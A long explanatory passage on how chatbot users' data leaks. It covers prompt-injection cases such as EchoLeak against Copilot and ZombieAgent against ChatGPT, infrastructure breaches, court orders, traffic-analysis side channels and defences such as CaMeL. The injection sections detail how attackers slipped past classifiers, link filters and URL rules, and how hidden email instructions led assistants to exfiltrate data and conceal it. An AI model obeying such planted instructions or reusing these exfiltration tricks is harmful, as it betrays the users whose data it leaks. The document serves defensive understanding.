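The next attack on Copilot didn't need a click. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, found it in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' report. The attacker only had to send one email to an employee whose company used Copilot, then wait for the employee to ask Copilot about something related to the email. Copilot would then retrieve the email along with the company's internal documents.

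Microsoft had safeguards at several points, and the attack got past each of them:

- **Detecting the injection.** A classifier checked incoming text for instructions aimed at Copilot. The attacker worded the email as an ordinary business request to the person receiving it, and the classifier let it through.
- **Removing links.** Copilot followed the email's instructions and put sensitive details from the internal documents into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software deleted outside links in the usual format but overlooked a less common way of writing them.
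- **Requiring a click.** The attacker had Copilot present the address as an image, which the application then tried to load automatically.
- **Blocking unknown sites.** The application would load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request, so the attacker sent the data through it.

The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. An employee would have seen a normal answer, perhaps with a broken image, and had no reason to suspect a theft.

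Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection extracted data from a product in real use. That claim seems too strong given the 2024 attack on the same product, but EchoLeak may well have been the first to do so without the user clicking anything.

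The attacker had no account at the company and never used Copilot directly. The attack depended on the employee's right to read the documents, so checking the employee's permissions would not have revealed a problem. This is another example of the confused deputy.

### The ChatGPT findings of January 2026

Users can connect ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive. In June 2025 researchers at Radware, a security company, reported an attack they called ShadowLeak. They hid instructions in an email, for example as white text on a white background, and ChatGPT's research tool followed them and sent out data from the user's inbox. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August.

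OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, so it could no longer add stolen text to the end. Radware's *ZombieAgent* (January 2026) describes how the company's researcher Zvika Babo got around this rule. His email supplied a separate address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT found the private text and opened the addresses in the order that spelled it out, without changing any of them. Babo could then read the text from his server's records.

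The rule failed because it controlled what an address could contain, but ChatGPT conveyed the information by choosing which address to use. Picking one of 36 addresses conveys log₂ 36, or about 5.2, bits, enough to identify one letter or digit. In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, this is a leak because the attacker's records would look different if the private text were different.

The requests came from OpenAI's servers before the user saw an answer, so security software on the user's computer could not have stopped them. Babo also found a way to make the attack last. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat that had already used a connected service, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and a connected service afterward. Instructions in a hostile file could therefore make ChatGPT save two rules to its memory. One told it to check for an email from the attacker whenever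 the user sent a message, and to carry out the instructions in that email. The other told it to save any sensitive information the user shared.

In another version, ChatGPT sent out addresses it had found in the inbox, and the attacker's server emailed the same instructions to those addresses. Babo also showed an attack that reveals no data but alters the medical history in a user's stored memories, which could lead ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

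Babo reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware, which sells protection against such attacks, says that one version of the attack worked every time in its own tests. The company that handles flaw reports for OpenAI also reproduced the attack. OpenAI says that a similar attack from 2025, an email about a new employee, worked 50% of the time. That test favoured the attacker because the user had asked ChatGPT to check every source about the process for new employees.

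A filter for harmful content would have found little to flag in these steps, because the harm came from their combination and above all from where the data went. The emails resembled office correspondence, the user's questions were routine, and the assistant is meant to search mailboxes. Copilot's answer was a project summary with an image, and each of ChatGPT's requests to Babo's server indicated a single letter.

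Filters designed to detect prompt injection are more likely to catch it, but EchoLeak got past Microsoft's. OpenAI says that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI also says that most attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model itself refuses.

### Injections on the open web

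Researchers built these attacks as demonstrations, so they reveal little about what people encounter in ordinary use. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague looked for real injections on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of an October 2025 web crawl, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases and then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000.

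The researchers had 15,387 injections after adding results from two other search services. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and nine of those were requests for the system prompt. More than half were meant to make the model produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers. Thousands of others came from site owners who wanted to keep AI companies from reusing their content, or to expose bots posing as people.

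Many of the injections had been on their pages for a long time. Among the pages for which the researchers found older copies in the Internet Archive, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, and 66% a year earlier. These figures probably overstate how long a typical injection lasts, because a search on a single date is more likely to catch long-lived injections than short-lived ones. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in the main body of pages were missing, although some sites may have been hiding them from automated browsers.

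Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, with each page in four formats. Small open models followed the injected instruction in 50 of 1,200 trials (4.2%). The closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 (0.6%) and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of the trials. Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the formatting that marks a passage as hidden from human readers.

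The models in this test had no private data and no tools, and success often meant something trivial, such as a summary in German, so 0.6% is not the chance that a connected assistant will leak data. The study could also find only injections that used familiar phrases. EchoLeak's email was written to avoid sounding like an injection, and it would have arrived in a private inbox that no web crawl covers.

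The difference between an untargeted page and a targeted email is easier to see if the chance of a theft is split into its steps:

P(theft) = P(read) × P(followed) × P(data within reach) × P(data gets out)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Whoever writes a web page doesn't know which assistant will read it, what the user will ask for or what the assistant can reach. Suppose that one in ten of the assistants that follow the page can reach private data, and that one in ten of those can send it out (both figures are invented). With the study's 0.6%, the page would succeed in 0.006 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006% of readings. The chance is tiny for any one user, but a million readings would still produce about 60 thefts.

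An attacker who targets a particular company can raise all these probabilities. They can find out which assistant its staff use and test different wordings on their own account until one works. They can write the email to match a question that an employee is likely to ask, and choose a way of sending the data out that they know works. Aim Labs and Babo prepared their attacks in much this way, and a single email was then enough.

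## How user data is exposed without any jailbreak

Chats also leak when nobody has attacked the model. Copies of a conversation sit in databases and temporary storage, pass through suppliers' systems and travel over networks. A content filter scores prompts and answers, so it cannot control who reads those copies.

### Software faults

In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in a stranger's history if both people were active at about the same time. OpenAI took the service offline and then found that the same fault may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window on 20 March. These details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. OpenAI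 didn't say how many subscribers that was, but believed that strangers had seen very few people's data.

The cause was a bug in a piece of open-source software that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch user information from a cache, which is a fast temporary store. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, with requests going in and answers coming out in the same order. The fault arose like this:

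1. A server asked the cache for Alice's data.
2. The server cancelled the request before collecting the answer, so Alice's data stayed in the queue.
3. The next request on that connection was for Bob's data, and it collected Alice's.

Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and Bob got an error message, but occasionally the type matched and he saw Alice's details. The bug had done little harm until early on 20 March, when a change OpenAI made to its server caused many more cancellations.

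OpenAI gave the software's maintainers a patch and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. A filter for harmful text could not have determined whose data it was.

Faults can also expose chats on the user's own computer. According to Fortune (2024), the ChatGPT app for Mac stored conversations as plain text until July 2024, when OpenAI began encrypting them after an engineer pointed this out publicly. This was less serious than the 2023 fault, because an intruder first had to get into the computer or run a malicious program on it.

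### Databases left open

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Fortune (2025) reports that Wiz found it "within minutes" of looking. The database held a large volume of chat history, along with secret keys and operational records. Anyone who opened it also had full control of it, so they could presumably have altered or deleted records as well as read them. Wiz alerted DeepSeek. It didn't say how many users' chats were in the database.

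A similar case came to light in October 2026. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found that an online storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files. More than 144,000 of them were chat logs containing personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) adds that the files included business documents.

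Nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor found the 302.ai files. That is only mildly reassuring, because a stranger may copy files from an open store before researchers report it and leave no trace, especially if the owner kept poor access records.

### Suppliers

A chatbot company may keep its own systems secure and still lose data through a supplier. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which analysed visits to OpenAI's website for software developers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers among the data, but no chats, passwords or payment details. Most of those affected were developers, though OpenAI clarified in December that the data also covered some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site. It did not say how many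 people were affected in total.

Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and sent OpenAI the data on 25 November. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers. The main danger from a list like this is fraud, because an attacker who knows someone has an OpenAI account can write a much more convincing fake OpenAI email.

A worse case followed a year later, involving the prompts themselves. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many other companies, called inference providers, which run the models. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Every prompt contained its own web links and login keys for empty Amazon cloud accounts. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys,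 so any attempt to log in with one showed that somebody had taken it from that prompt.

The bait revealed intruders at three providers. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, though the earliest intrusion dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and they tried some of the keys within hours. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

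Some customers had asked for "zero data retention", under which a provider doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. This limits what a thief can find in stored records, but an intruder inside the provider's systems can copy each request as it arrives. At two of the three providers, some of the stolen requests were labelled zero-retention, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest from the news site anoni.net.

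The same digest describes leaks that required no break-in. On some marketplaces, the cheapest seller handles a customer's request. Sellers could switch on logging, read the prompts and keep them. Some appeared to be individuals working from home connections, and they tried to log in to test servers that Dragos had set up. A customer might think a request goes to one company when it passes through several, each of which can read all of it.

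OpenRouter removed three providers on 22 November and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection point for a particular model. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the English version of the digest, an endpoint must pass a check to regain the label, and OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter notified customers who might be affected but had not named the three providers by 1 December.

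### Shared links

Users sometimes publish their own chats by accident. A sharing feature puts a copy of a chat on a web page that anyone with the address can open. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists public sharing among the ways that outsiders can obtain conversations. A user may create a link for one friend, but a search engine that finds the page can show it to anyone who searches for the right words. Chats shared by ChatGPT and Grok users appeared in search results this way in 2025.

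A user who shares a chat can expose it to people they didn't mean to reach, even without an intruder or a software fault. Taking down the page later doesn't delete copies that other people have saved.

### Court orders

A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wants ChatGPT's records as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all future ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users deleted, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI would normally have removed deleted chats within 30 days, so users could reasonably have believed that chats they deleted that summer would soon be gone.

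OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company said the Times was still demanding that it keep some user data from April to September. That demand didn't cover conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over chats, starting with a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The order did not cover customers on business and education plans or those using the programming interface, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

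OpenAI and the Times disagreed about how much this threatened users' privacy. Stuckey, writing for OpenAI, said the demand fell short of the company's privacy standards, although OpenAI was removing personally identifiable information from the chats. A spokesperson for the Times told Fox News no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI itself was anonymising the chats and a protective order restricted their use.

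District Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026), Judge Wang had relied on three safeguards: the removal of identifying details, the protective order, and the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and news articles.

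Sampling protects any single chat better than it protects a frequent user. Suppose the full set had held 20 billion conversations, so that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 1,000 conversations in that period would have had this chance of finding at least one in the sample:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Removing names helps, but it can't reliably make a conversation anonymous. A patient who describes a rare illness, her job and her small town may be easy to recognise even if software has deleted her name. The protective order probably matters more, because it limits what the lawyers who read her chat can do with it.

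This disclosure is not a breach of confidentiality as defined so far, because a court authorised the new readers, but it is still a reason to care about how much a company stores. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said that if the companies "really cared about privacy", they wouldn't collect all this data to begin with. That is too harsh when users want to reread their chats later, but he is right that a court can't demand records that no longer exist.

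### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can't read a chat may still be able to work out what it is about. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as they write it. Encryption hides the words in each packet of data but barely changes its length:

size of encrypted packet = size of text + a constant

If each packet carries one token, an eavesdropper can subtract the constant overhead from each packet's size to get the length of every token. If each word is one token and includes the space before it, "Her appointment is at three" becomes 3, 12, 3, 3, 6. Many sentences fit that pattern, but a long answer provides hundreds of such numbers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that an earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

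In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify only the subject of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on new wordings.

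A useful attack has to pick out a few sensitive conversations from a great many ordinary ones, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case where only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. If r is the share of those conversations that the eavesdropper catches and f is the share of ordinary ones that set off a false alarm, then

precision = r ÷ (r + 10,000 × f)

where precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are about the subject. For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% when the eavesdropper caught between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. For eight of them, it was still 100% at half.

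These figures are uncertain because the test appears to have included only about 2,340 ordinary conversations, a fifth of 11,716. For four other models, projected precision fell to 10.5% when they caught half of the targets, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm in a test of that size. A classifier with no false alarms in such a small test could easily have a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,340, which would reduce its precision to about 4.5% when catching 20% of the targets. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading the projections conservatively.

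Even 4.5% could be useful to a government, because a flagged conversation would be about 450 times as likely as a random one to concern the chosen subject. The government could then watch the users whose chats were flagged more closely and combine evidence from several of their chats. Microsoft says possible eavesdroppers include people on the user's Wi-Fi network and state agencies with access to an internet provider. It is most concerned about oppressive governments that look for conversations about subjects such as protests, elections and journalism.

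McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. Paganini explains in *AI chat privacy at risk* that OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each piece of a streamed answer so that the piece's size no longer reveals the token's length. Mistral's fix is similar.

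When McDonald and Bar Or tested this padding on one Microsoft-hosted model, the classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. The score averages precision over different levels of recall, and random guessing would score a little under 50%, because nearly half of the test conversations were about money laundering. The researchers think the attack is probably no longer practical against padded answers. That is plausible, because a modest loss of accuracy can ruin a search for one conversation in 10,000, but the padding doesn't hide the timing of the packets, which better classifiers may be able to use.

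Providers could reduce the leak by sending several tokens together, which makes the answer appear less smoothly, or by adding fake packets. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, fake packets typically doubled or tripled traffic, and neither method removed the leak completely.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The categories were broad, such as summarising and writing code, and each contained only ten prompts. The researchers ran open models on their own server, so they did not test whether the commercial repairs work, but their result suggests that unprotected services are still vulnerable to traffic analysis.

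### Retention, training and human review

A provider can also read users' conversations lawfully, within its own terms. Of the three large providers, Anthropic has the narrowest terms for personal accounts: its staff can open a chat only if the user has shared feedback or there is a safety reason. OpenAI's terms allow access for more purposes, and Google warns Gemini users about human reviewers.

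Training, storage and human review are separate, though users often treat them as one choice. At OpenAI, opting out of training also stops staff from reading a user's chats to improve the models, but staff can still read them to investigate abuse. Deleting a chat is a separate step that usually removes the stored text after a delay.

A model trained on users' conversations might memorise part of one and reproduce it for a stranger. Stored conversations can be stolen, exposed by software faults or disclosed under court orders. Storage is probably the greater worry for most people, because the incidents with DeepSeek and 302.ai exposed chat logs, while no published study has extracted a user's conversation from a commercial model.

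### When safety monitoring adds readers

A filter processes every conversation it checks, including private ones. If it computes a score and then discards the text, it adds little risk. But a provider that wants to investigate attacks usually needs to keep some of the text, and perhaps let someone read it. This is why Anthropic requires customers to let it store their Fable data for 30 days.

After OpenRouter's announcement, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax said on 24 November 2026 that its security system had copied web addresses from some requests into a log and automatically opened some of those addresses. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* reports that the affected requests included some that OpenRouter had labelled as zero retention. MiniMax switched the system off for the affected routes and deleted the addresses. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached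 outsiders, apart from the visits to the addresses.

Keeping a web address can expose more than the address itself, because some addresses let anyone who has them open a private document. If the patient pasted in a private link to her test results, a security system that opened the link could download the results. Opening it could also use up a link that works only once. The system was presumably meant to detect dangerous sites, and it could have protected some users while downloading other users' documents.

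Records can also protect confidentiality. After the March 2023 fault, OpenAI searched its logs to find out whose data had gone to the wrong person, and it could not have warned the right people without those logs. Logs also help a provider notice a jailbreak spread over many messages. Deleting everything immediately would make both tasks harder, so it is more useful to ask how long to keep records and who can open them.

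Human review raises a further problem because the chats that a filter flags by mistake tend to be sensitive. A filter for harmful content looks for talk of poisons, violence, weapons and suicide, so the innocent people it flags will include a patient asking what dose of her medicine is lethal, a woman describing her husband's threats and a teenager writing about self-harm. These people have more to lose than most if a stranger reads their chats. Some of them may also need a person to step in, which is the best argument for review. But they may avoid these subjects if they know that certain words will lead someone to read what they wrote.

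## What does protect user data, and how far

Most measures that protect user data are ordinary security engineering, and they work whether or not anyone can jailbreak the model. Each one reduces some kinds of leaks but not others.

| Measure | Leak it reduces | Main cost | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks outside the model | Users reading records they have no right to | Keeping permissions up to date | Injections that use the victim's own rights |
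| Separate storage for each user | One user's data reaching another | Engineering work | Data that leaves the user's own store |
| Limits on outgoing data | Theft by prompt injection | Live browsing and other features | Any channel left open |
| Removing duplicates, differential privacy | Recital of training data | Differential privacy lowers quality | Stored chats and text in the context |
| Short retention | Theft or seizure of old chats | Lost history and logs | Copying as data arrives |
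| Sealed hardware | Staff or intruders reading data during processing | Special hardware and outside audits | Hardware flaws and the company's own decisions |
| Pattern filters | Recognisable card numbers and keys | False alarms | Private facts in ordinary words |

### Permission checks and separate storage

When the patient's assistant requests a clinic letter, software outside the model should check her login and return only letters she is entitled to read. The model then never receives another patient's letter, so no prompt can extract it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing this check at the resource itself, such as the database or the payment system, and calls instructions alone "a weak defense". ChatGPT's connected apps follow the same principle. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, connecting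 an app doesn't override the connected system's permissions.

The check fails if the assistant logs in with its own account that has broad access, because the database then checks the assistant's rights instead of the user's. OpenAI therefore advises companies to give an agent short-lived credentials that cover one task and one resource. If a credential only allowed reading the clinic's letters for ten minutes, the assistant couldn't use it to send email, and a thief couldn't use it after it expired.

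Permission checks would not have stopped EchoLeak, which used the employee's own access. Being able to access something also doesn't mean being allowed to use it for any purpose. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The payment is within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract.

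David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the patient has no right to search her mailbox, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search it while handling the stranger's email. This rule would block most of the email attacks described earlier, but it would also stop the assistant from finding an old letter that a new email mentions, which is the kind of task people want an assistant to do.

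Providers also have to keep each user's data separate in storage. They can label every record with its owner and include the owner in every search, or give each customer a separate database and encryption key. Labels are cheaper, but a single search that omits the owner can expose everyone's data. OpenAI's cache had a similar weakness in March 2023, when it returned data without checking whose it was. Providers must also separate an assistant's memory by user, because hostile text saved during one user's chat could otherwise affect another's. Separation doesn't help when the hostile text is in the memory saved for the victim, as in Babo's attack on ChatGPT.

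### Closing the way out

An attacker who has taken over an assistant still has to get the data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate externally. He noted that companies had usually fixed such attacks by blocking the external communication, but that they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources on their own.

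Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in a session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. Meta's third property also includes changing things, such as deleting files, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An email assistant could comply in any of these ways:

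- It reads only emails from trusted senders.
- It has no access to private data, for example because it runs in a test environment.
- It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The first option means ignoring most new correspondents, and the second removes most of what an email assistant does. The third is the most practical, but it depends on people reading what they approve, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. It could browse the web first, then permanently disable outside communication before opening private files. Any hostile instructions from the web would still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

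ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies the same idea to a finished product. OpenAI offered it to enterprise customers in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in early June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says the mode limits browsing to saved copies of pages, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network. This should stop Babo from spelling out private text through a choice of web addresses, because his server would receive no requests.

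A hostile page or PDF can still change ChatGPT's answer in Lockdown Mode. In The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, OpenAI says it can't guarantee that no data will get out, partly because apps the user leaves connected may provide another route. The same article calls the loss of features significant, and OpenAI doesn't think most users need the mode. That seems reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT to draft letters, but less so for someone who has connected a mailbox full of medical correspondence.

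### Whether prompt injection can be removed

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed that by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database can never treat the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text.

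He therefore thinks developers should assume that an attacker can sometimes control the model, and should use ordinary software to limit what it can do. He advises them to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use for a language model. He worries that history will repeat itself, because web developers adopted better defaults against SQL injection only after about a decade of data leaks.

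This is an unproven judgement about how current models work. Training has made some models much harder to attack with prompt injection, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. But an attacker who can retry needs only one success, so even a low failure rate matters when the assistant can access a whole mailbox.

### CaMeL: separating commands from data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, accepts that a model can be fooled and limits the consequences. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

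1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted email.
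5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If Bob's address is already a trusted one, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

Willison proposed the two models in 2023, but without the tracking in the last two steps. In that design, a hostile email couldn't add a step to the program, but it could get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The program would then send the attacker whatever the user had meant for Bob. CaMeL tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and its policies use these tags to allow or deny each tool call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

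Willison also points out that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own device. The company that runs the privileged model would then receive the patient's request but not the contents of her mail.

#### Measured security and loss of usefulness

Several groups have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases involving office work, banking, travel and Slack. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1 as the model, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 0.2% but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 82.7% to 38.0%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks got past CaMeL, and the assistant completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Zero successes in 629 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5% (roughly 3 ÷ 629), and this limit applies only to attacks like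 those in the test.

Part of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to write the whole program before the email is read, so it can't add a step when the email turns out to require one. A patient might reasonably ask it to "do whatever the clinic's letter asks", but CaMeL would struggle with that request. Another part comes from the policies. Hempel and colleagues ran their tests without a person who could approve blocked actions, so each block stood. A real user could approve some of them and get more done, but might start approving everything if asked too often. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies.

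In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) switched off the policies and kept only the fixed plan. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, this version of CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tasks differ from AgentDojo's, so the gap between the studies can't be attributed to the policies alone. The drop was smaller for the stronger models, which suggests that it will shrink as models get better at planning. CaMeL also uses almost three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, according to its developers' figures, which Hempel and colleagues cite.

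#### Remaining gaps

A hostile email can still make the quarantined model return a false summary, and it can influence which of the planned steps the program takes. The tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program sets a reply to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions an illness. If the email doesn't mention one, the reply stays "no", and the interpreter may still treat it as unconnected to the email, although anyone who receives the reply learns something about the email's contents. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that their extension of CaMeL also has this flaw.

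They built that extension because agents that are secure individually can be insecure when they work together. In their demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a hidden instruction. A second agent put the text into a request to a third, which mistook the hidden instruction for part of its user's request and emailed the details to an outsider. All three agents were running CaMeL. In a larger test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran it separately. Passing untrusted text between agents through a separate channel reduced the rate to zero. GPT-5.5 also scored zero without any defence, so the test is no longer very informative about the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this score does not prove immunity, because attacks tailored to the model might still work.

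A less strict design preserves much more of the assistant's usefulness. Hempel and colleagues' KAIROS lets the assistant work normally but holds back doubtful actions until a second model has compared them with the user's request. In their test, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time and the assistant completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. In another test, where the attacker kept rewording the injections, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Some succeeded because the user had told the assistant to follow a document, and the second model treated the attacker's text in it as authorised. For an assistant that handles medical letters, CaMeL's stricter rules may be worth the lost convenience.

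### Training data

Developers can reduce memorisation by searching the data for identical passages before training, and often for near-identical ones, and keeping only one copy. This takes fairly little compute, and Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that it helps a great deal. But a model can memorise a passage it has seen once, and the search may miss a patient's diagnosis if ten documents each word it differently.

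Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. Let D be a set of training data that includes one person's record, and D′ the same data without it. Let M be the training process, which involves some randomness, and S any set of possible results. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, and S contains every version of the model that would recite the patient's phone number when given a certain prompt. If the chance of getting such a model without her record is one in a million, the chance with it is at most

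e¹ × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 2.7 in a million

The guarantee covers the trained model, so it holds for any prompt, including jailbreaks not yet invented. Filters and refusal training offer no comparable guarantee.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025, *VaultGemma*) trained Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start, keeping ε to at most 2 and δ to at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. In each training step, they calculated how each piece of text would adjust the model, reduced any adjustment above a fixed size to that size, and added random noise to the total. Each step used about 518,000 pieces of text, so common patterns still stood out from the noise, but one person's letter would not.

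They then gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never reproduced them, even approximately, whereas every earlier and later Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages.

VaultGemma's privacy protection came with a large loss of quality. The model scored 11.2% on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier. Some loss seems unavoidable, because a fact that appears in only one document is hard to distinguish from a private detail during training.

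The guarantee also protects pieces of text, not people. Each piece is 1,024 tokens long, and repeated pieces count separately. With k copies, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), so with ε = 2 it grows from about 7 for one copy to 55 for two. Some documents appeared in VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, which gives e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. At that point the guarantee has no practical value, although the model may still not have memorised the text. Differential privacy therefore works best on data without duplicates.

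### Stored chats

The simplest protection for a stored chat is to delete it. If someone has chatted at a steady rate for three years, a thief who copies a store that deletes everything after 30 days gets about 3% of their history (30 ÷ 1,095). Short retention also limits what a court can demand later. But users lose old conversations, and the provider loses records it might need to investigate an attack. Deletion also doesn't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive, as Dragos found intruders doing at three inference providers.

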